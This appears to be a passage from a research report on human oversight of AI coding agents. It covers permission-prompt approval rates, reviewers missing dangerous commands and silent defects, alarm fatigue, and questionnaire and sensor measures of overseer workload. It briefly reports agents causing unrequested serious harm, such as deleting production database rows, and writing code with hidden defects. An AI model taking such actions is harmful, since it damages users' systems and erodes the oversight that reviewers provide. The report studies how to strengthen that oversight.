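The decline with repetition supports a hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. But repetition within the session explains only some of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. Perhaps they already had the habit of approving requests without close review from their own work, or saw little reason to protect a test environment. People would probably take more care over their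 own production database, so the experiment may understate how much they catch when a mistake would have real consequences for them. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which ought to have made them more careful than usual.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the average catch rate does not show whether a few people read every prompt or everyone reads about one prompt in seven. If lapses are random, a second reviewer would raise the catch rate to about 25%. But if a careful minority catches all the dangerous commands, an organisation would gain more by identifying those people.

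The same design means that the drop from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Only testers who generated many prompts could see the dangerous command after 50 others, and they may have been faster and less careful from the start.

Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits from a low figure for people, so an independent replication would be useful, though the gap of 75 percentage points is wide enough that a large error would still leave the classifier ahead. Willison (2026), in a commentary also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people stop reading confirmations but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious about the comparison, saying that for someone who checks every action carefully, handing approval to the classifier is "arguably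 a regression".

Some evidence also comes from real work. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 flagged by its safety systems, and had a model grade any harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Artificial stakes are less of a concern here, but the two groups may not be comparable, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier jobs.

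### What an approval rate can show

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This does not prove that they are inattentive. If 30 of 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 970. Someone who rejected 30 prompts at random would also approve 970, but would catch only about one dangerous command on average. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which commands were dangerous, as the experiment's designers did.

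If the testers refused harmless prompts about 3% of the time, as users do in general, their catch rate of 13.6% implies a d′ of only about 0.8. Professional testers who had read a clearly dangerous command should have recognised it much more reliably than that, so most of them probably hadn't read it. The estimate is rough because Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts.

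Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they do not approve everything by reflex. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command does. They may reject one for reasons unrelated to safety, such as that it picks the wrong database or does too much at once. Plans are also written in ordinary language, while commands can be hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

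Approval can also be quick for reasons other than trust. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. The paper warns tool makers against treating repeated approval as a preference. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests, again as a hypothesis, that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary pay less attention to its requests. Those developers would look careless in the approval data even though they were supervising in another way. Only 20% of the developers in the study checked afterwards by logging or auditing what their agents did.

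Many people avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Of the 290 file incidents, 80 involved automatic approval, and some of the users in those cases had accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that people still see, and it may leave out the least patient users.

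### Careful people who still miss the fault

Reading everything would not be enough either. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36 people felt confident while missing silent defects. Each participant completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

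Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect.

The researchers reviewed recordings and logs to find where each attempt broke down. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this defect, and neither would a test with cancelled charges. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. The 43 failures divide as follows.

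| Where the attempt broke down | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 34 cases, the participant never produced anything that would have exposed the defect. Being more willing to object would have helped these participants little, because bad code looked the same to them as good code. In signal detection terms, their checks gave them almost no sensitivity to that defect.

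Knowledge of programming helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

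The tasks were short, and one participant said they felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest defect to 75% on the easiest, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The breakdown of failures is probably a better guide to real work than the overall rate.

### Alarm fatigue

Hospitals and security centres have had a similar problem for years, though their alarms go off because a machine has detected something. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) collected the main figures in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*. Cvach (2012) reported up to 350 alarms per bed per day in intensive care, or about one every four minutes. Burdick and colleagues (2023) reported that between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms are invalid. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) and Drew and colleagues (2014) found that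 staff exposed to so many false alarms respond more slowly to real events.

Security teams surveyed by the security company Vectra AI in 2023 received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% to be false. By those figures, a team can handle about 1,480 alerts a day and receives about 760 real ones. It could handle every real alert if it could identify them, but it would miss about two-thirds of them if it chose alerts at random. These numbers are rough because Vectra AI sells software for detecting attacks and the teams estimated their own false alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues (2022) found that analysts learn to ignore whole classes of alert that harmless local activity explains. This saves time, but it can lead them to miss an attack that resembles that activity.

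Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when emergencies are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of emergencies and goes off in 5% of checks when nothing is wrong. If one check in 1,000 involves an emergency, the monitor produces about 50 false alarms for every real one. *Humans and Automation* attributes many neglected alarms to designers who ignored the base rate of emergencies when they set the alarm's threshold.

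A nurse with alarm fatigue distrusts the machine and a complacent operator trusts it, but both stop paying attention. Approval prompts can produce either attitude. A developer may click through them because the agent is usually right, or because the prompts are usually pointless.

### Remedies with evidence behind them

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for declining detection on long watches. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, reduced or eliminated the decline. Telling people how they were doing also worked, but urging them to pay attention did not. In another experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both missed targets and slow responses.

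The argument for rotating staff is based largely on the same findings. Swapping overseers every half hour makes sense if they are watching agents live, but it is harder to justify if each person moves to another queue of prompts.

Rest is less likely to help with rare faults. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of improving searches for rare targets, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only one that worked was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them. It also increased false alarms, so people had probably become more willing to report a target rather than better at recognising one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did no better than having two people screen every image. Research on such planted items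 continues, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the tendency to miss rare targets "particularly stubborn".

The cockpit experiments suggest that giving overseers nothing else to do while they check something important would reduce complacency. They also suggest that software with varying reliability keeps people alert, but nobody would make an agent less reliable on purpose. Real failures may briefly have the same effect. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people faced a defect after an intervening correct task, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

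Participants in that study also improved, catching 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. They checked about as often as before but recognised more of the defects. Practice may account for some of the gain, but the gain also fits Mackworth's finding about feedback, and an organisation can try giving feedback at little expense.

Reducing false alarms treats the cause of alarm fatigue, but a hospital that does this simply by making its monitors less sensitive will miss more emergencies. A better detector avoids that trade-off, and so does removing prompts for actions that can do no harm. Fewer prompts might keep an overseer's catch rate closer to the 17% that Anthropic's testers managed early in their sessions than to the 5% they fell to later. Even at 17%, an overseer approves about five out of six dangerous commands.

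## Measuring workload by asking overseers

Many missed faults are discovered months later, if at all, so an organisation needs an earlier sign that its overseers have too much to do. The easiest way is to ask them. To measure cognitive workload, the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up, researchers mostly use a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. It dates from the 1980s and was first used in aviation.

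### How the questionnaire works

In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland (1988) used results from 16 experiments, ranging from simple mental tasks to simulated flight, to choose six scales for rating workload. They define workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. The same task can therefore be a heavier workload for one person than for another, depending on their skill and how well they try to do it.

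After doing the task, the person marks a point on a line for each scale. In the computerised version described in NASA's manual, each line has 20 equal intervals and the marks are converted to numbers from 0 to 100. Five lines run from low to high, while the performance line runs from good to poor, so a higher number always means more workload.

Next come the weights. Six scales make 15 possible pairs, and for each pair the person picks the one that contributed more to the workload of that task. The number of times they pick a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is the weighted mean:

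workload = sum of (rating × weight) / 15

Suppose an overseer has spent an hour approving or rejecting an agent's changes to a database.

| Scale | What it asks | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and remembering did the task require? | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity did it require? | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure did you feel? | 70 | 4 | 280 |
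| Performance | How successful were you? (good to poor) | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work to perform at that level? | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged did you feel? | 50 | 2 | 100 |

The products add up to 1,015, and dividing by 15 gives a score of 67.7. The "raw" version of NASA-TLX skips the weights and averages the six ratings, which gives 51.7.

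Physical demand explains more than half of the gap. It has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the weighted score, but it counts for a sixth of the raw one. Without it, the raw average would be 61.0. The other 6.7 points come from this overseer giving the most weight to mental and temporal demand, which also had the highest ratings.

Many researchers use the raw version because it is quicker and seems to work about as well. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, looked at 29 studies that compared the raw and weighted scores. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart concluded that "you can take your pick". Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, point out that anyone who answers the 15 questions consistently ends up with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.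 The top scale then counts for a third of the score and the bottom one for nothing, even if the person thought all six mattered almost equally.

*Investigating the Task Load* (2025) instead argues for keeping the full procedure because the raw and weighted averages can differ greatly in particular cases, as they do here. For desk work, the raw version's main fault is that low physical demand pulls every score down. This does little harm when comparing two ways of doing the same desk job, but it matters when comparing a score with published ones.

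Such comparisons are often difficult because researchers don't report how they calculated the score. Babaei and colleagues examined 75 papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people interact with computers. Researchers reported using the raw version in only 14 of the papers and the weighted version in two. In 14 papers, the researchers had changed the scales, for example to seven or ten points.

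### What a score means

Published workload scores give a rough idea of what is normal. Babaei and colleagues cite Hertzum's 2021 review of 556 papers, which found an average of 42, and Grier's 2015 review of 1,173 scores, which ranged from 6.2 to 88.5. In two of Grier's samples, people only waited and still scored 12.0 and 14.8.

Averages also differ between jobs. Hertzum's *How Demanding Is Healthcare Work?* combined 87 studies, 37 of them in real clinical settings. In those settings, clinicians averaged 49 overall, with nurses at 63 and physicians at 40. The overseer's weighted score of 67.7 would be higher than the nurses' average, while the raw score of 51.7, from the same answers about the same hour of work, would be close to the average for all clinicians.

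No agreed score marks the point where a person becomes overloaded. Hart called this point the "redline" and wrote in 2006 that researchers were still far from defining one that holds across different tasks. A score of 70 doesn't mean that someone is using 70% of their capacity, so it isn't comparable to the 70% of working time that air traffic planners use as a limit. An organisation could find its own redline by adapting Naito's method for capping review hours, using overseers' scores in place of their daily workload.

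It is safer to conclude from these scores that one task felt harder than another than to say by how much. Hart and Staveland cautioned that equal steps on their scales may not represent equal steps in workload. According to a 2015 study by Estes that Babaei and colleagues describe, ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so a task that scores 80 is not a third more demanding than one that scores 60. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions whether it makes sense to average the six ratings at all.

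### Objections and replies

People usually fill in the questionnaire after the task, when they have forgotten much of it. Hart and Staveland acknowledged this, noting that each moment's experience replaces the last. A single rating also mixes the peak, average and total workload in unknown proportions. An overseer who had seven quiet hours and ten frantic minutes, and needs a colleague on call, might give the same score as one who was steadily busy all day and needs fewer agents to oversee.

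Shorter intervals between ratings help, and so does a reminder of what happened. NASA's manual reports that in two simulations, including one of helicopter flight, the ratings people gave after watching a replay correlated highly with those they had given at the time. An overseer could similarly review the agent's log before answering.

Differences between people are a bigger problem, because one person may give a score of 70 to a workload that another scores at 50. Hart notes that people adjust their use of the scale to the range of tasks they have met, so an overseer who has only ever handled two agents may give five agents the top rating. But Hart and Staveland found that people put tasks in much the same order even when they disagree about absolute values. An organisation can therefore learn more by comparing each overseer's scores over time than by comparing overseers with one another.

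In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants overseeing an agent rated from 1 to 5, after each task, how thoroughly they had checked its suggestions. Participants who gave higher ratings overall had not checked more than the others. But when a participant rated a task higher than they usually did, they had generally spent longer on it and run the code more often. Sixteen participants caught a silent defect in one task and missed one in another, and their ratings averaged 0.93 points higher for the task where they caught the defect.

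Critics also object that the six scales overlap, since people who report high mental demand tend to report high effort too. Hart replies that overlap is expected if all six measure aspects of the same thing. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, doubt that they do, citing earlier statistical work suggesting that the questionnaire does not measure a single quantity well. They replaced the frustration scale with one for emotional demand, and the performance scale with one for the demand of monitoring one's own performance.

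Hart and Staveland's own validation study, with six men and 13 tasks, fits parts of both views. Together, the six ratings explained between 78% and 90% of the variation in a single rating of overall workload, depending on the kind of task. This suggests that the ratings share a common core and that one question would often be enough. The argument for asking all six is that they help to locate the cause of a high workload. If time pressure is high and mental demand is low, an overseer probably needs longer deadlines more than simpler cases. Performance was the weakest of the six ratings and had little relation to overall workload.

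The performance scale also confuses people because it runs in the opposite direction, with low marks for good performance. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), some developers noticed this only after completing several tasks. Someone who did very well but marked 90 instead of 10 would add 13 points to their raw score, as much as some of the differences researchers report between tools.

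These disputes rest on a disagreement about what workload is. A review cited by Babaei and colleagues counted 68 definitions. Some describe the demands of the task, some the effort a person makes, and some the gap between what the task needs and what the person can give. An overseer's workload can be high under one definition and low under another.

### Why a reviewer who stops reading may report low workload

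Hart and Staveland observed that people facing extreme demands can reduce the workload they feel by dropping tasks, lowering their standards or refusing to try harder. A reviewer can do all of this by approving items without reading them.

Suppose the overseer in the example gives up after a few weeks and starts clicking "approve" without reviewing the changes. The agent's changes are as complicated as before, but mental demand might fall from 80 to 20, temporal demand from 70 to 20, effort from 65 to 15 and frustration from 50 to 10. The performance rating might improve from 40 to 20, because nothing has visibly gone wrong. With physical demand still at 5, the raw score drops from 51.7 to 15.0, about the same as for people who only waited. A manager who looked only at this score might assign the overseer more agents.

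High scores can also mislead. Hart points out that watching for rare events looks easy but can produce a very high workload because it is so tedious. An overseer who watches one reliable agent all day may therefore report more strain than one who approves hundreds of prompts with little scrutiny. Babaei and colleagues add that failure can raise the workload people feel, so when an overseer makes many errors, those errors may be partly responsible for a high score.

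The questionnaire is much more useful alongside a measure of how well overseers are checking, such as the share of planted faults they catch. If workload scores fall while the catch rate holds steady, the work has probably become easier. If both fall, overseers have probably stopped looking. A high score with a good catch rate may mean that overseers are coping only through an effort they can't keep up, which the catch rate alone wouldn't show until they tired.

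### Ratings during the work

Researchers can also ask people to rate their workload repeatedly while they work. One such scale, the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, tracks workload over time and can show a ten-minute peak. But each question interrupts someone who may already have too many interruptions, so it has to be very short.

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) avoided interrupting people by splitting the work into seven-second clips. In each clip, a swarm of simulated drones flew across the screen and one disappeared. The 34 participants then reported the missing drone's colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. The researchers varied the number of drones from clip to clip to see whether the previous clip affected the rating.

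Compared with when the number of drones stayed the same, people tended to report equal or higher workload after a small decrease and equal or lower workload after a small increase. For example, 12 drones felt harder after 14 than after 10. Their accuracy hardly changed. When the number changed by eight or more, the differences in reported workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. The effects were modest, and watching seven-second clips is very different from overseeing a system for an eight-hour shift. Still, the results suggest that workload ratings depend on what someone was doing just before, and that felt workload can change without a change in accuracy.

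Other questionnaires also have drawbacks. The Subjective Workload Assessment Technique allows only three answers per factor, and people must first rank 27 combinations of answers, which Hart and Staveland considered tedious. The Multiple Resources Questionnaire asks about 17 separate mental resources, such as short-term memory and recognising words, on the theory that two tasks interfere most when they need the same one. Babaei and colleagues compared it with NASA-TLX in an online experiment where 100 people tried an unfamiliar way of entering text, at either an easy or a hard level. They found little evidence that the two questionnaires agreed or reliably detected differences in difficulty.

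### Recent scores from people supervising machines

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 used NASA-TLX to measure the workload of people who supervised robots, and most compared supervision with manual control. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), ten people drilled with a two-armed robot. Their raw score averaged 61.7 when they controlled it remotely and 32.9 when it did part of the work. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), 16 people averaged 32.5 with a joystick and 18.3 when they supervised the arm with the help of eye tracking. They also performed better when supervising, finishing sooner and slowing down less when they had something else to monitor.

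The gap was smaller in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026). Its 24 participants scored 11.87 on a 21-point scale when they steered the swarm directly and 9.66 when they worked through a helper robot that herded it. The lower score converts to 43 on a scale of 0 to 100 if the points run from 1 to 21, or 48 if they run from 0 to 20.

An overall workload score can also hide changes that cancel out. *HORUS* (2025) tested a mixed-reality display for managing teams of robots and found almost the same overall workload as with ordinary remote control (2.43 against 2.48 on a scale of 1 to 5). But mental demand was higher with the display (3.1 against 2.5) and frustration was lower (1.6 against 2.5). The display may have replaced an irritating job with one that needed more thought.

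*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found a similar pattern among programmers. The 62 who used AI assistants reported slightly more mental demand than the 14 who did not, but less time pressure, effort and frustration. With only 14 people in the second group, small differences could easily be due to chance. In *AgentStepper* (2026), developers who used a special debugging tool to look for faults in coding agents reported less workload on all three tasks than those without it. The researchers left out physical demand because it doesn't apply to computer work, which is sensible but makes their overall scores hard to compare with those from other studies.

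These results mostly show that people find it easier to supervise a machine, or to use a better tool, than to do everything by hand. They are little help in estimating how many agents one person can oversee, because they compare ways of working rather than numbers of agents.

### The "brain fry" survey

In March 2026 many news outlets reported that overseeing AI was giving workers "brain fry". The original study, *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the *Harvard Business Review*. The researchers, from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. They define brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Some respondents described a "buzzing feeling", mental fog or headaches.

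The most widely repeated figure, 14%, is the share of AI users who said they had ever experienced the fatigue called "brain fry", according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Someone who had experienced it only once would count, so the figure doesn't show how many people have it at any given time. The headline of Particle.news' *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users* wrongly attributes the study to Harvard, which only published the article, and wrongly limits the 14% to heavy users, when it covers AI users in general. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives rates of 26% for marketing, 18% for software development and about 9% for management, though each of these groups is much smaller than the whole sample.

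According to Particle.news, workers who did a lot of overseeing reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Such percentages depend on how the researchers numbered the answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, a rise from 3.0 to 3.42 is 14%, but if the same answers were numbered from 0 to 4, the rise would be 21%. The figures therefore indicate that people who oversee more feel more strain, but not how much more.

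The survey was cross-sectional, meaning each person answered it once. It can show that oversight and fatigue occur together, and in which jobs, but it can't show that one causes the other, although The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* states that overseeing too many tools "triggers cognitive exhaustion". Companies may give the most AI tools to people whose jobs were already the most demanding. Bedard told Axios that the researchers had seen the problem in people regarded as high performers, who may have had heavy workloads before they had any agents. Tired people may also remember their oversight duties as heavier than they were. The survey could also understate the link between oversight and fatigue, because anyone who had already quit from exhaustion would be missing from the sample.

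The same caution applies to the finding that workers felt more productive with up to three AI tools and less productive with more. The finding compares different people rather than the same people before and after they added a fourth tool. Three is also the number of sessions that developers typically run at once, but a tool is not an agent, and someone can use four tools without supervising any of them.

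The researchers also link brain fry to more errors and a stronger intention to quit. The survey counts only reported errors, so it misses any that nobody noticed. BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so it has some financial interest in reporting a problem that better management could solve. A stronger study would survey the same workers before and after they started overseeing agents, or randomly assign them different numbers of agents, and would plant faults for them to find.

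## Measuring workload from the body, behaviour and surroundings

Questionnaires interrupt overseers or rely on their memories, so researchers have looked for signs of workload that overseers don't have to report. Sensors can track the brain, eyes, heart and skin continuously. Software logs cost less to collect and show how overseers behave. Planted errors show whether overseers catch faults.

### Signals from the body

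*Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (Alsanousi and Prabhu, 2026) reviews 25 experiments and 12 earlier reviews published since 2021. Alsanousi and Prabhu found that the signals closest to brain activity are the hardest to record outside a laboratory, while those a wristband can pick up respond to many things besides thinking. No signal was both specific to mental effort and ready for everyday use. The table draws mainly on their summary.

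| Signal | What the sensor records | Usual change with more mental effort | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | Stronger theta waves at the front of the head, weaker alpha waves | Movement, muscle activity, fatigue |
| fNIRS | Oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface | More oxygen behind the forehead | Head movement, sensor position, dense hair |
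| Pupils and eye movement | Pupil width, blinks and where the eyes rest | Wider pupils, longer looks, fewer blinks | Lighting, direction of gaze, what the task requires people to look at |
| Heart-rate variability | Time between heartbeats | Faster, more even beats | Exertion, breathing, emotion, temperature |
| Skin conductance | How well sweat lets the skin carry a small current | Higher level, larger brief jumps | Heat, exertion, emotion |

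Electroencephalography (EEG) has the strongest evidence. Software splits the brain's electrical signal into frequency bands and measures the power in each. Theta waves, at 4 to 8 cycles per second, strengthen over the front of the brain when a person holds more in working memory. Alpha waves, at 8 to 12 cycles per second, weaken as a brain region becomes more engaged. *EEG measures of cognitive workload* pooled 45 results from 24 studies with 723 participants and found that theta power was 0.68 standard deviations higher under heavier load (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.95). Alpha power was only 0.25 standard deviations lower.

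An effect of 0.68 is respectable in psychology but a weak basis for judging one person at one moment. If the readings under low and high load form bell curves of equal width, 0.68 standard deviations apart, the best cut-off classifies about 63% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The effect of load on alpha and theta also depends on the task. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes a study in which a heavier load lowered alpha but left theta unchanged while people memorised material. When they later had to recognise it, a heavier load raised theta and left alpha unchanged. An overseer does both kinds of task when they take in an agent's plan and then check whether its actions match.

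Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead to measure oxygen in the blood. Active brain regions draw more blood, so oxygen levels rise a few seconds after the effort begins. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (Diarra, Theurel and Paty, 2025) covered 35 studies of people in real or nearly real working conditions. Oxygen behind the forehead rose with workload in air traffic controllers and office workers. The reviewers consider fNIRS tolerant of movement, but Alsanousi and Prabhu count head movement among its main problems.

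A manager who saw an overseer's fNIRS signal drop would not know whether the overseer had too little to do or far too much. The signal may fall at very high workload as well as at low workload, perhaps because the person is exhausted or has given up. It also shrinks with practice, so an expert may show a weaker response than a beginner doing the same job.

Pupils widen within a fraction of a second of mental effort, because the brain system that regulates alertness also affects the muscles of the iris. A meta-analysis of educational tasks cited by Alsanousi and Prabhu found that pupils were 0.72 standard deviations wider during hard tasks, which separates easy from hard about as well as theta waves do. But lighting can easily hide the effect. An overseer who switches from a dark terminal window to a white web page will have narrower pupils however hard the page is to understand. *Comparing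 Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* lists emotion, age, lack of sleep, caffeine and alcohol as other influences on pupil size.

Extreme load may also reverse the pupil's response. In *Cognitive load influences oculomotor behavior in natural scenes*, people did an n-back task, comparing each item with the one shown n steps earlier. Their pupils widened slightly as n increased, then narrowed sharply when n reached nine or ten, though people varied a great deal.

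Eye movements are a less consistent measure of effort than pupil size. Organisations may get more use from an eye tracker by checking whether a reviewer ever looked at the line containing a fault. A reviewer who never looked at the line could not have caught the fault, although looking at it doesn't guarantee understanding it.

A resting heart beats slightly unevenly, because the vagus nerve keeps adjusting its pace. Mental effort weakens this influence, so the heart beats faster and more evenly. Researchers often measure the unevenness with RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences:

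RMSSD = √[ average of (each interval − the previous interval)² ]

If four successive intervals between heartbeats last 800, 850, 810 and 840 milliseconds, the differences between them are 50, −40 and 30, and RMSSD is about 41 milliseconds. Intervals of 800, 810, 800 and 810 milliseconds give an RMSSD of 10 milliseconds, which would be consistent with a higher workload.

The evidence for measuring workload by heart-rate variability, including the RMSSD metric, is mixed. In a driving simulation with 892 people, described by Alsanousi and Prabhu, RMSSD fell under higher load, but average heart rate separated the conditions better. In an assembly task with 27 usable recordings, RMSSD did not correlate with workload. *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* tested wearable sensors in simulations of military medical flights. Heart-rate variability clearly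 separated rest from work, but it tracked NASA-TLX scores only after the researchers adjusted for each person's baseline.

Heart data are also too coarse to judge single decisions. *Guideline for the application of heart rate and heart rate variability* recommends recording for at least five minutes, and a reviewer can answer dozens of approval prompts in that time. Ordinary activity adds a lot of noise. According to Diarra and colleagues, heart rate has varied by up to 50% in field studies but by no more than 10% in laboratories.

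Skin conductance is the least specific of the five signals. Sweat glands respond to the part of the nervous system that prepares the body for action, whatever the reason, so a change in conductance is better evidence that something has affected a person than that the person is thinking hard. Conductance rose during demanding phases of a simulated flight, but in another study it could not reliably distinguish levels of workload in a complex, changing task.

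Stress affects several of these signals at once. *Sensitivity of Physiological Measures of Acute Driver Stress* pooled driving studies and found that stressful driving raised heart rate by 0.42 standard deviations and widened pupils by 0.46. An overseer worried about a deadline could therefore produce similar readings to one working through a difficult case.

### Training a workload classifier

Since single signals distinguish levels of workload poorly, researchers often feed several into a classifier. They record people doing easy and hard versions of a task and label each recording "low" or "high". Software then removes blinks and muscle noise, cuts the recordings into short windows, and reduces each window to a few numbers, such as theta power and pupil width. A simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the window "high" if the total passes a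 threshold. Training adjusts the weights so that the classifier's output matches the original labels as often as possible.

Combining signals helps most when different things disturb them. Lighting affects pupil size but not heart rate, for example, so each measure can make up for some of the other's failures. Conklin and colleagues cite laboratory accuracy above 90% for combinations of body-worn sensors and eye tracking. Alsanousi and Prabhu describe a system for predicting the difficulty of flight tasks that scored 0.998 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They warn that many such studies use a few dozen people, often students, in controlled conditions.

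Some high scores come from a mistake in testing. Kingphai and Moshfeghi, who reviewed 108 papers in *Mental Workload Assessment Using Deep Learning Models from EEG Signals*, warn against shuffling the windows of a recording before dividing them into training and test sets. Neighbouring windows are nearly identical, so after shuffling, the classifier is tested on windows that closely resemble those it trained on. If a person does an easy task for ten minutes and then a hard one for ten minutes, the classifier can also learn to tell the tasks apart by something else that changed over time, such as the fit of the headset or the person's tiredness. Testing on a whole session left out of training removes both shortcuts.

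A classifier that passes a fair test can still fail in three other ways:

- **A new person.** People differ in their resting heart rate, brain activity and response to effort, so one person's normal reading may look like another's overload. Recording each person's baseline helps but takes time.
- **A new day.** Electrodes sit in slightly different places, and the person may have slept badly. *Open multi-session and multi-task EEG cognitive Dataset for passive brain-computer Interface Applications* reports average accuracy that ranged from 64% to 70% across three sessions.
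- **A new task.** A classifier trained on memory tests may have learned the signs of holding letters in mind, which are not necessarily the signs of judging whether a database change is safe.

Accuracy is lower in conditions closer to real work. For masons working with robots in a virtual training environment, EEG alone gave 72% accuracy, and pulse and skin sensors gave 60%. Diarra and colleagues report the accuracy of all three together as 86% in one passage and 78% in another.

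Even a classifier with 90% accuracy could produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an overseer is overloaded for 5% of an eight-hour shift, or 24 minutes, and the classifier correctly classifies 90% of both overloaded and normal minutes. It would flag about 22 of the overloaded minutes, along with about 46 minutes when the overseer was not overloaded.

A system can still use such estimates if false alarms do little harm. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) connected an EEG estimate of workload to a realistic air traffic control simulator. Twelve trainee controllers handled traffic with and without automated help, which switched on when their EEG indicated high workload. The help came on mostly during the demanding periods and reduced the controllers' workload.

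The experiment shows that software can act on brain signals during realistic work, but it was small and took place in a simulator. Heavy traffic usually makes controllers busy, so a count of aircraft might have triggered the help at similar times. According to Diarra and colleagues, the need for frequent recalibration may also limit the use of EEG systems in real operations.

Sensors measure a reviewer's effort, which is different from accuracy, and better sensors would not change that. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it may appear relaxed on every sensor, just as they may report a low workload on a questionnaire.

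### Second tasks and review logs

Researchers can also estimate workload by giving people a simple second task. In the peripheral detection task, which Kingphai and Moshfeghi describe, drivers respond whenever a light appears at the edge of their view. As driving gets harder, they respond more slowly and miss more lights. Review software could do something similar by showing a small square at random in a corner of the screen.

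A second task measures spare capacity, which people can create by neglecting their main job. A reviewer who has stopped reading will probably respond to every square immediately. The squares also add interruptions to a job that already has many, so they suit a short trial better than daily use.

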